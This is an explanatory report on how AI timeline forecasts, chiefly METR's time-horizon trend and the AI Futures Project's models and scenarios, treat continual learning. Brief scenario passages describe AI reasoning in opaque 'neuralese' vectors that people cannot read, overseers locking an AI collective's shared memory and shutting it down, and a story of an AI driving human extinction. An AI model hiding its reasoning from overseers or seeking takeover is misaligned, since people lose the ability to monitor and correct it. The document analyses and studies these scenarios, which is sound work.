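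| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Time at four months each | Time at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Six months of work (1,000 hours) | 6.0 | 24 months | 42 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

Errors in the starting point have a fairly small effect on the dates. If the true horizon is 2.3 times longer or shorter than 16 hours, the dates move by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower. Requiring higher reliability delays the dates more. Because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, a work-month at 80% success would take another 8 to 10 months at the faster rate, or 14 to 18 at the slower.

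The table shows when AI might complete month-long tasks like METR's. Using those dates to predict when AI can do a month of ordinary work assumes that the tasks require as much learning as the work does, and that agents' ability to learn within a task will keep pace as tasks get longer. Nobody has tested these assumptions, because almost all the data come from tasks of less than 30 hours.

If a month of an experienced employee's work would take a newcomer 5 to 18 months, as the contractor comparison suggests, an AI that always works as a newcomer needs a horizon of roughly 835 to 3,000 hours. Reaching that horizon would take 23 to 30 months at the faster rate and 40 to 53 at the slower. These figures probably overstate the delay, since even a newcomer gains experience over a project of that length.

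Continual learning could also change the slope of the trend. METR accepts that there is a good argument that the trend will eventually accelerate, because an AGI would have an infinite time horizon. An AI that kept learning for as long as it worked would be one way to reach such a horizon, and its arrival might look like a sudden upward bend. If long tasks need such learning and it doesn't arrive, the trend could flatten instead.

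No task in METR's suite depends on an earlier one, so AI could reach a 167-hour time horizon on that kind of task on schedule even if lasting learning were certain not to arrive before 2045. Replacing experienced employees could take much longer. Any forecast that uses a time horizon as the threshold for a wider milestone has to account for that difference. This includes the AI Futures Project's forecast of an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff.

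## How does the AI Futures Project's timeline model treat it?

The AI Futures Project published timeline models in April and December 2025. Both use METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. Continual learning isn't on the first model's list of missing abilities, and it isn't one of the factors in the project's main account of the second. AI's lack of continual learning can affect the forecast dates only through other numbers, such as the time horizon a fully automated coder would need. The forecasters set most of those numbers by judgement.

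### The April 2025 model

The project's first model, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of AI overtaking people at every kind of cognitive work. The model predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The definition also requires that the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers.

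The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough. In March 2025, the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and they estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month projects in a real company would probably be good enough, but on METR's tasks he required a horizon of ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard student who also worked at METR, required only a month and a half.

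Lifland set a longer requirement partly because the people METR timed didn't know the code. He also thought that they were less skilled than the best engineers and that real work comes with poorer feedback. Going from six months to ten years takes 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months, and familiarity with the code accounts for only part of that. Lifland expected familiarity to matter less on longer tasks. For an AI, that depends on whether it can keep learning throughout a very long task.

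The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench's research engineering problems. The forecasters then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, each gap would take to close. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates. Each row of the table adds a difficulty to those above it, and the figures are medians in months.

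| Gap | What the AI must now handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
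| Specialization | The exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Many more copies than engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Specialization is one of the smallest gaps, even though it sounds the most like learning on the job. Lifland's estimate is short because developers can usually fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) for a particular use fairly quickly. Jurkovic's estimate is 0.4 months, or about 12 days. Both estimates cover the time developers would take to prepare an AI for a company's projects. They don't account for whether the AI would then keep improving at those projects, so this gap relies on retraining as a substitute for continual learning.

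FutureSearch came closer to the issue in its notes on feedback loops. It argued that AIs would need memory to deal with dozens of colleagues whose goals are unclear and keep changing, and that they would have to understand a company's objectives as these evolved. This is much of what an employee learns in the first six months. These demands may be one reason FutureSearch's estimate for that gap was three times Lifland's, but the forecasters also cited the lack of easily obtained feedback and didn't estimate the effect of memory separately.

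The list reflects what the project thought was missing when it began writing *AI 2027* in early 2024. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long-horizon agency (tasks with many steps). On that view, developers mainly needed to train models on longer tasks.

*Comments on AI 2027* quotes a critic who objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so new gaps tend to appear once AI has closed the old ones. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, but concedes that people once made this mistake about chess. Continual learning seems to support the critic, because the April table had no row for it, yet by December Kokotajlo considered its absence one of the two most plausible limitations of current AI.

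The row for other gaps is meant to cover such surprises. FutureSearch allowed almost 15 months for it. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast* argues that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. FutureSearch's median from this method was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

### The argument over the growth curve

Lifland gave a 45% chance that the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially even without AI speeding up research. In that version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

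T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. With T at 4.5, the total can't exceed 45 months however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

A computational physicist who went through the code in mid-2025 pointed out that this date depends on neither the starting horizon nor the required horizon. Another reader had lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which moved the median to 2035 but left the most common arrival date in the simulations at 2026.

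The model's accelerating curve makes it hard to account for a missing ability. Suppose the lack of continual learning means a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 100 years on METR's tasks instead of ten. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the longer requirement adds 15 months to the forecast. On the accelerating curve it adds less than two and a half, because the last few doublings take hardly any time.

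The two sides also disagreed about whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, though they weren't sure this would carry over to AI. The physicist replied that an amateur with good tutorials might manage a week-long job, but a year-long one takes someone with years of experience. There are also fewer examples of long projects for a model to train on. If long projects depend on experience that an AI can't accumulate, each doubling should get harder for it.

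Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary. But he argued that the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons, because extending the horizon from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than extending it from one day to ten. He had already revised the model to make acceleration more likely as the horizon grew. He also accepted that someone very confident there would be no built-in acceleration should think superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still more than 10% likely.

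His example is convincing for tasks that would take centuries, but the forecast depends more on tasks that take between a day and a few years, the period over which human workers gain most of their experience. Nobody had measured AI on tasks of that length.

The May 2025 revision moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 on the horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the gaps method. The biggest cause was better modelling of diminishing returns to research. He didn't add a gap for learning on the job.

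### Three stages from coding to superintelligence

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single three-stage model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The project leaves continual learning to forecasters' intuition.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The forecasters extend METR's trend, guess the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and use this to set the effective compute required. They then allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for doublings that become easier or harder. They don't model progress in data separately because they assume it keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

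An Automated Coder has to get as much done on its own as today's human coders would without any AI. This is a weaker test than being 30 times as fast as an engineer, and it leaves some room for an AI that can't learn on the job. Such an AI could be worse than a veteran at work that depends on knowing a codebase's history, and make up for it by being quicker at everything else. This only works up to a point, because somebody still has to do the veteran's work, and an AI company that has replaced all its coders has only the AI to do it.

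The second stage automates "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher and can automate AI research completely. People develop research taste over years of running experiments, but in the model, AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. The forecasters estimate the rate from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. An AI's own research experience isn't a separate input, so the model wouldn't distinguish between a system that learns from its past experiments and one that forgets them.

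In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The project defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. How quickly superintelligence arrives depends largely on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before.

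One milestone in this stage is the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It must be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. A company could use those months to write manuals or train the AI on its records, much as Davidson allows a year for changes to workflows. People get better at many of these jobs with experience, so continual learning probably matters more for this milestone than for coding. The model is also least informative here, because it converts ability at AI research into general ability only very roughly.

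### Why Kokotajlo doubts that it has to come first

In remarks published with the December model, Kokotajlo discussed the two limitations he takes seriously, continual learning and data efficiency (the ability to learn from few examples). He thinks there has been some progress on both, but he wouldn't be very surprised if that progress covered only a small part of the distance to human level. He also finds it plausible that human-level continual learning is just a few years away.

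His main reason for not delaying the forecast is that AI research might speed up dramatically without either ability. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting some acceleration. He thinks it quite plausible that much larger versions of current systems, trained on far longer and more varied tasks, could automate almost all AI research. Lessons from all the deployed agents might make up for needing so many examples. Very large file systems, regular weight updates and quick training on new tasks might make up for the lack of continual learning. Once research is going much faster, he expects the missing breakthroughs to follow soon.

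In this account, continual learning is a result of automated research, not a condition for it. The argument depends on substitutes for continual learning, but Kokotajlo says only that they "might compensate" and gives no probability that they will. Regular weight updates also cause catastrophic forgetting if developers make them too often or with too little data.

Kokotajlo says his forecast could move a lot in either direction if he knew how an AI's performance rises with the time it spends on a task, whether that curve has been improving, and how far it is from the human curve. *EdgeBench* has since provided curves of this sort for AI agents, and they have been improving quickly, but only within single runs.

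After weighing these arguments and others, he kept the model's median for an Automated Coder and widened the range on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of there still being no AGI in 2050.

### Where a sceptic could put it

The project's website lets users enter their own parameters. Someone who thinks continual learning is necessary could start by requiring a longer time horizon for an Automated Coder, as Lifland did in April to account for other differences between METR's tasks and real work. The effect depends on the growth curve. The table shows how long AI would take to reach various 80% horizons, starting from three hours, which is roughly what a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies. The calculation sets the first doubling at four months and leaves out changes in computing power and AI's help with research.

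| 80% horizon required | Each doubling 10% quicker | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 25 months | 38 months | 58 months |
| 3 work-years | 27 months | 44 months | 74 months |
| 10 work-years | 30 months | 51 months | 94 months |
| 30 work-years | 31 months | 57 months | 116 months |

Making the requirement ten times longer, from one work-year to ten, delays the forecast date by about four months if doublings keep getting faster, 13 months if they come at a constant rate, and three years if they get slower. A sceptic who accepts the acceleration would therefore hardly change the date by raising the requirement.

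The growth curve is therefore the more important setting. Kokotajlo reports that switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth, with his other parameters unchanged, delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date becomes 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model for being so sensitive, and says that changing only how much harder or easier each doubling becomes could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model.

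Kokotajlo argues that METR's time-horizon trend should accelerate because an AGI would have an infinite horizon, a point METR also accepts. If growth stayed exponential, there would always be some project length at which employers should prefer a person, but he expects AI eventually to be better at every length. One reader objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system with a finite horizon. The AI Futures Project replied that exponential trends are generally more common, but that METR's should accelerate on the way to AGI.

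People outperform AI on long projects partly because they learn as they work. An AI that beat them on projects of any length would have to learn as well as they do or find a way around it. Assuming that the horizon goes to infinity therefore comes close to assuming that the problem of continual learning will be solved somehow. A smooth curve spreads the gains from that solution over the years before anyone has found it.

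Kokotajlo mentions a different approach, which gives new paradigms some chance each year of changing the slope. This approach suits continual learning better if continual learning needs a distinct discovery. A 15% chance each year, for example, would mean a median wait of a little over four years, and the trend could stay exponential, or even slow down, until the change came.

The remaining option is to adjust the model's answer by hand. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which he moved to mid-2032. He also raised his 90th percentile, which had been 2062. He made these changes mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and limitations, and because data might be a bottleneck. The data problem overlaps with the lack of continual learning, since a single job supplies so little data to learn from, but the two are not the same.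 The year and a half he added is for everything the model may have missed, so someone who considers continual learning essential would probably need to add more.

### What changed the dates in 2026

The project has revised its forecast several times since. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They listed four main causes:

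- METR had released Time Horizon 1.1.
- They added results for three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Progress on continual learning isn't one of these changes. The last change, cutting the required horizon from three years to one, is still relevant because the required horizon should reflect any missing ability. At a constant four-month doubling time, the cut shortens the forecast by about six months. Kokotajlo in effect decided, based on a model whose weights stay fixed in use, that METR's tasks were a better guide to real coding than he had thought.

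The project also compares real events with its AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. At the higher pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This method also doesn't treat continual learning separately, so a lack of it would affect the result only by slowing the progress they measure.

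By August the forecasters were unhappy with relying on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways of estimating when one would arrive. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

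In the simple version of the uplift method, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. The present uplift is very uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, while Kokotajlo treats a METR study's figure of 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

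Coding uplift is a better measure than the time horizon for anyone concerned about learning on the job. It comes from engineers' ordinary work, so it should already be lower if an assistant wastes their time by forgetting what they told it last week. Extrapolating uplift is harder. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, discusses this problem for AI systems' judgement and alignment (whether they do what people intend). He argues that weaknesses in these areas have already held uplift down, so the trend should account for them. But if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, and the work needs all three, they could become the bottleneck and slow the trend. His argument applies equally well to continual learning.

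The full model has a setting that could represent such a bottleneck. It controls whether AI automates coding tasks roughly all at once or whether a long tail of tasks remains after AI can do most of them. Work that depends on months of experience would belong in that tail. However, the AI Futures Project chooses the setting so that AI always automates the whole tail eventually, because it considers it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding tasks forever.

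All three methods gave similar dates, and the August medians were only slightly earlier than April's. Lifland again lengthened his forecast to account for unknown mistakes and data bottlenecks. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to account for unknown factors. The agreement between methods provides little evidence about continual learning, because each extends a trend from a period in which AI progressed mostly without it.

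The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development.

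A direct measurement of research speed is stronger evidence for Kokotajlo's argument than anything he had in December 2025. If METR is right, AI without human-level continual learning is already accelerating AI research considerably. But the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher requires much more than a twofold speed-up. A company would have to prefer having only AI researchers to having a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Those people would bring years of experience and keep learning. A large speed-up in work that people still direct doesn't show that AI could do that work alone.

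Others were more cautious about the new date. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam extended his criticism of METR's trend to the project's forecasts, citing data from Google as well as OpenAI. The evidence behind METR's estimate is also hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important parts, saying the data were proprietary and could help competitors.

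METR reported no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. But Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. If agents' inability to retain what they learn were holding back research at Anthropic, outsiders would expect that analysis to cover it.

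## When does continual learning arrive in detailed scenarios?

If the AIs in a scenario run a company for months, the writers have to decide how those AIs keep what they learn, whereas modellers can fold continual learning into another number. Continual learning arrives in 2027 in one detailed scenario and in 2033 in another. In both, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company before it can learn as efficiently as a person, so neither scenario requires human-level learning for automated coding.

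Dates in a scenario are less precise than median forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) focused *AI 2027* on that year because it was their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster. The scenario's biggest advance in learning efficiency comes about eight months into 2027, so a fivefold slowdown would move it to around May 2030.

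### AI 2027, month by month

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever developer is in the lead. OpenBrain takes a small first step towards continual learning in late 2025, when it trains Agent-1 and then keeps updating it with new data or partly retraining it to fix weaknesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland give two examples in *Footnotes*. The company might generate practice data in obscure programming languages, or design a curriculum that teaches the model to use Slack. Someone at the company has to notice a weakness before retraining can fix it.

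In early 2026, Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Users cope by splitting a day's work into smaller pieces. Despite these limits, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI, and the plot depends on this early speed-up.

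The first large change is in January 2027, in a chapter called "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning". OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on games, coding problems and research tasks. Each day it replaces the weights with a version trained on data the previous day's version produced. OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland budget about $4 billion a year for this, or 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour.

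With Agent-1's help, OpenBrain retrains much more often than companies did before, and it reaches daily updates without a breakthrough. This takes retraining close to its limit as a substitute for continual learning. It still differs from learning on the job because Agent-2 learns mostly from tasks that OpenBrain sets for it. The company doesn't release Agent-2, so there are no outside customers whose corrections it could learn from. The story doesn't explain how daily updates avoid catastrophic forgetting.

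By March, copies of Agent-2 in three data centres are producing training data, while two more data centres are used to update the weights. Thousands of copies also work as researchers and help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs that go into the next model, Agent-3.

One is "neuralese recurrence and memory". Current reasoning models plan by writing text to themselves, and each token of that text can carry only about 17 bits (log₂ of a vocabulary of 100,000). The vectors inside the network contain thousands of numbers, so feeding them back into the model without first turning them into words could carry over 1,000 times as much information. Agent-3's long-term memory works the same way, storing bundles of vectors instead of written notes. Some memory banks last for a single task, and others are shared by all the agents that work for one person, one company or one type of job.

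These shared memory banks are the closest thing in *AI 2027* to Patel's video editor. An agent working for a channel in June could use what another agent learned there in April, and vectors might preserve the owner's taste better than written notes. The lessons are stored in memory rather than in the weights, so this is continual learning only in the broad sense.

The other breakthrough is a better version of iterated distillation and amplification. Developers "amplify" a model by letting it think for longer, running many copies and keeping only the best results. They then train a new model to reach those results directly, and repeat the process. If the old model found a bug after a hundred attempts, the new one might find it on the first. AlphaGo learned to play Go this way. The method had mainly worked where a computer could check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but in the story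 the models have become good enough at judging more subjective work for the method to work there too.

Agent-3, the story's superhuman coder, raises the speed of algorithmic progress to four times normal in March and ten times by June. This faster research makes computing power the bottleneck, because its supply grows no faster than before. OpenBrain therefore stops launching giant new training runs and uses near-continuous reinforcement learning instead. The AIs' work also accumulates across the company. When human researchers suggest an idea, they often get a report showing that the AIs tested it thoroughly three weeks earlier.

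### The arrival of an efficient learner

In September, Agent-3's research produces Agent-4, which AI 2027 describes as about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the human brain. Earlier models were far less efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the brain's computation over 30 years at 10²⁴ FLOP, so Agent-4's methods would need 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match one person's skills. OpenBrain now has the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips (a 2022 Nvidia design), which together provide 4 × 10²² FLOP a second. The whole cluster could therefore do 30 years of human learning in about 28 hours.

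The same figures can be used to estimate how much compute learning a single job would take. A brain uses about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP in six months. Multiplying that by 4,000 gives about 26 minutes of OpenBrain's total compute. The company could easily spare that much for a skill that hundreds of thousands of copies will share, but not for every customer's video editor. The estimate covers only compute, and Agent-4 could still need many more examples than a person would. AI 2027 makes Agent-4 more data-efficient than Agent-3 but doesn't quantify the improvement.

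OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, so each copy does about a year of work every week. Its staff begin to talk about what "Agent-4 thinks", meaning the whole collective. Kokotajlo and Lifland justify this wording by saying that the copies are more alike than the members of any human organisation and have far fewer factions. Their justification does not rely on the collective learning from everything its copies do.

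Shared memory does matter to the collective. In one of the story's two endings, government and company overseers lock the shared memory bank, and half a million copies lose their "telepathic" communication and have to send each other English messages on Slack instead.

AI first learns faster than people in the other ending, in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which arrives around the end of 2027 with only a few months of real experience in most professions. It makes up for this by reading and reasoning a vast amount and by learning faster than any human, though some people briefly remain better at niche skills. Agent-5 is the first AI in the story that clearly passes Patel's test, and by then AI has already automated AI research.

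### Could the story do without it?

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1 from Agent-2's initial training. It removes the vector-based memory so that people can read the model's reasoning. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. So under the scenario's assumptions, research can go extremely fast without the March memory breakthrough. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenBrain has Agent-4's help in training Safer-1 and the two models differ in other ways.

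AI 2027 doesn't treat neuralese as essential either. As far as its writers knew in April 2025, leading companies weren't using it in their best models, and the writers guessed that the gains didn't yet justify the slower training. A model can normally practise predicting every word of a known sentence at once, but with neuralese it has to work through the sentence one token at a time. The writers expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027. If it didn't, they thought models might learn to think in a compact artificial language instead. They also allowed that the first AIs to automate research might still reason mostly in honest English.

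Two other problems, research taste and cooperation, would be harder to remove from the scenario. OpenBrain struggles to train research taste because, as with learning on the job, feedback is slow and examples are few. In June, human researchers still contribute enough that removing them would slow research by 50%. Cooperation is a problem because large organisations made of Agent-2 copies don't work very well.

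OpenBrain solves both problems through practice. Once AI has automated coding, it can quickly build training environments in which a thousand copies get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a research problem, and score higher for more impressive results. The scenario therefore depends less on any particular memory design than on whether simulated projects can replace years of real ones. Someone who doubts that they can should expect the scenario to stall between March and September 2027, when AI can write all the code but people still choose the experiments.

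### The early steps compared with late 2026

The scenario's first predictions have been fairly accurate. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with predicting the rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026. Alexander, who wrote that post, also helped write the scenario, but the description fits what happened. Kokotajlo says AI companies' revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted, which suggests that customers will pay a great deal for models that don't learn on the job.

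The claim that agents would be bad at even simple long tasks has proved less accurate. METR measured a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and agents in *EdgeBench* improved over long runs. The comparison to a scatterbrained employee better describes what happens between tasks, when agents in both tests lost what they had learned.

Developers have also continued to patch and replace their models, as they do in the story from late 2025. The public still gets new weights every few months rather than every day, but this doesn't yet contradict the story, where daily updates begin in January 2027 in a model that OpenBrain keeps private. If a real company started updating a private model daily, outsiders might not find out for some time.

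The research speed-up is the most informative comparison. In the story, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027, and Agent-2, with its daily updates, triples it. By METR's November estimate, AI's contribution at Anthropic was about five months ahead of this schedule. If the estimate is right and Anthropic isn't secretly updating its models every day, research has accelerated as much as it needed to in the story, without the daily updates introduced there in January.

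Continual learning in the broad sense may already have begun inside the companies. One respondent to the survey of AI safety researchers suggested that internal agents might share a lot of what they know through codebases and skill files. If so, written notes are already substituting for some of what weight updates and vector memory do in the story.

### A slower story with two kinds of learning

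Romeo Dean, a member of the *AI 2027* team, later described his own central expectation in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025). He wrote it on three Sundays, says it isn't very well researched, and calls the endings weak. It is still useful here because it separates lasting learning from efficient learning, while most forecasts treat them as one thing.

For the first several years, AI companies rely on retraining instead of continual learning. By 2027 they are in what Dean calls a deployment race. A company with 100 times as many users can collect 100 times as much feedback, including what people say in their instructions, their tone, and whether they later change the AI's work. The company filters this feedback and trains the next version on it, so customers' corrections reach the weights only in a later model that everyone shares. Better products then bring in more users.

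This makes AI very profitable without automating AI research. At the start of 2030, the best models have an 80% time horizon of one work-month on an extended version of METR's tasks, but only eight hours on a newer set that resembles real coding more closely. Companies can't easily generate automatic feedback or human examples for long, complex projects, and the models don't generalise much beyond the task lengths they trained on. AI is speeding up research at AI companies by 40%.

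That figure looks low. *AI 2027* puts the speed-up at 50% by early 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 was higher than both figures. At Anthropic, at least, the gap between tidy benchmarks and real work has so far slowed research less than Dean expected.

Coding becomes fully automated in January 2033. The model that achieves this was trained for more than six months on huge amounts of user data, so periodic retraining is enough for this milestone too. The story then splits into branches, each with a different discovery about learning.

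In the faster branch, AI automates the rest of AI research within about a month. By April this has produced "brain-like algorithms" that are around 1,000 times as data-efficient as earlier ones. The company spends a couple of months on safety before training the new system, which is far beyond human ability by the end of the summer. Efficient learning is a by-product of automated research here, and once it exists, getting to superintelligence takes weeks.

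In the slower branch, the leading company works out in early 2033 how its AIs can learn on the job. Until then, it had to gather data centrally and train a new version. After the discovery, each copy can update efficiently where it is deployed, and the company can combine insights from many copies without making the model worse. This resembles continual learning in the strict sense more closely than anything in the first half of *AI 2027*. Dean credits the discovery to the company but doesn't say how much AI contributed. Spies soon pass the method to China, and other companies invent it independently within months.

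Learning on the job then drives the automation of research. The AIs' research taste rises from around the 30th percentile of AI company researchers to nearly the 90th by early 2034, because they learn from being deployed at those companies. A Chinese system fully automates AI research in late 2034, and superintelligence follows in June 2035. Getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes 29 months instead of about 18 because of American and Chinese sabotage.

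The branch with continual learning is the slow one because its AIs still need a lot of experience, which they gain only as fast as companies can put them to work. The number of robots and users therefore starts to matter, which is partly why Dean has China overtake the United States. A data-efficient system can learn the same lessons from far less material. If Dean is right, solving the "lasting" half of continual learning would help a great deal in ordinary jobs but wouldn't by itself set off an explosion in research. He describes his views on the bottlenecks in each paradigm as naive guesses, so the contrast between the branches is more useful as a distinction than as evidence about dates.

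### Lasting memory as a starting premise

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about how superintelligence could lead to human extinction. In the story, a company called Galvanic develops an AI called Sable. Sable differs from existing models mainly in that it has a more humanlike long-term memory, which lets it keep what it learns, and performs better the more machines it runs on.

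Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain in detail how the memory works or how long it took to develop. Sable has it when the story begins, so the plot doesn't depend on whether human or automated researchers invented it. The argument is about what such a system might do, and it would be the same if Galvanic built Sable in 2027 or 2045, so the story can't support any particular date. The story does suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares consider lasting memory important enough to mention among the few changes that separate current AI from a dangerous one.

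### Why the 2040 in AI 2040 isn't a forecast

The AI Futures Project describes its scenario *AI 2040* (2026) as a recommendation, not a prediction. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 only because the American and Chinese governments act to delay it, and without them it would have come in 2030. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plot, the two countries make a verifiable deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, then spend a cautious decade making AI safe. The much later date in the title therefore reflects this policy, not greater scepticism within the group or an allowance for a missing ability.

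The deal would probably still affect continual learning. In *AI 2027*, the better learning methods come from thousands of AIs doing research at great speed, which the deal is meant to prevent. If continual learning is a by-product of automated research, slowing that research should delay it too. But if a small human team could discover it with modest computing power, a deal that mainly restricted large projects might not delay it. One critic made a closely related objection, that the plan does nothing to stop people from finding a fundamentally more efficient learning algorithm. Another reader called this overstated because the plan includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The disagreement is partly about whether an important advance in learning would need enormous computing power.

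A consultant whom the project paid to criticise drafts of the scenario questioned its assumptions more broadly. The consultant argued that measured capabilities have improved astonishingly fast but effects on the world have lagged well behind, and that anyone who predicts a sudden takeoff should explain why the next decade will be different. One possible reason for the lag is that neural networks rely more on memorisation than people do. If so, they would do well on tasks similar to their training data and look more adaptable than they are. They would struggle particularly in jobs full of unfamiliar details, where learning on the job matters most.

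The consultant preferred the explanation that intelligent workers don't automatically produce cumulative progress. Psychology has had decades of clever, hard-working researchers whose results often didn't accumulate. This is a particular problem for Agent-4's collective, whose 300,000 copies achieve a year of progress each week only if they build on one another's findings. A shared memory full of unreliable results could set them back.

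Kokotajlo denied that the team had accepted a sharp takeoff uncritically. He pointed to his record of predictions since 2021 and argued that speeding up AI research inside companies is itself a real-world effect, probably the most important one. METR's later estimate supports his point about the speed-up but doesn't resolve the objection about cumulative progress.

### Scenarios that leave the course of progress open

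Some organisations describe several possible futures, which lets them include one where AI never gains an ability it now lacks. The OECD considers four broad courses plausible up to 2030: AI progress could stall at about the current level, slow, continue, or accelerate until systems broadly surpass people.

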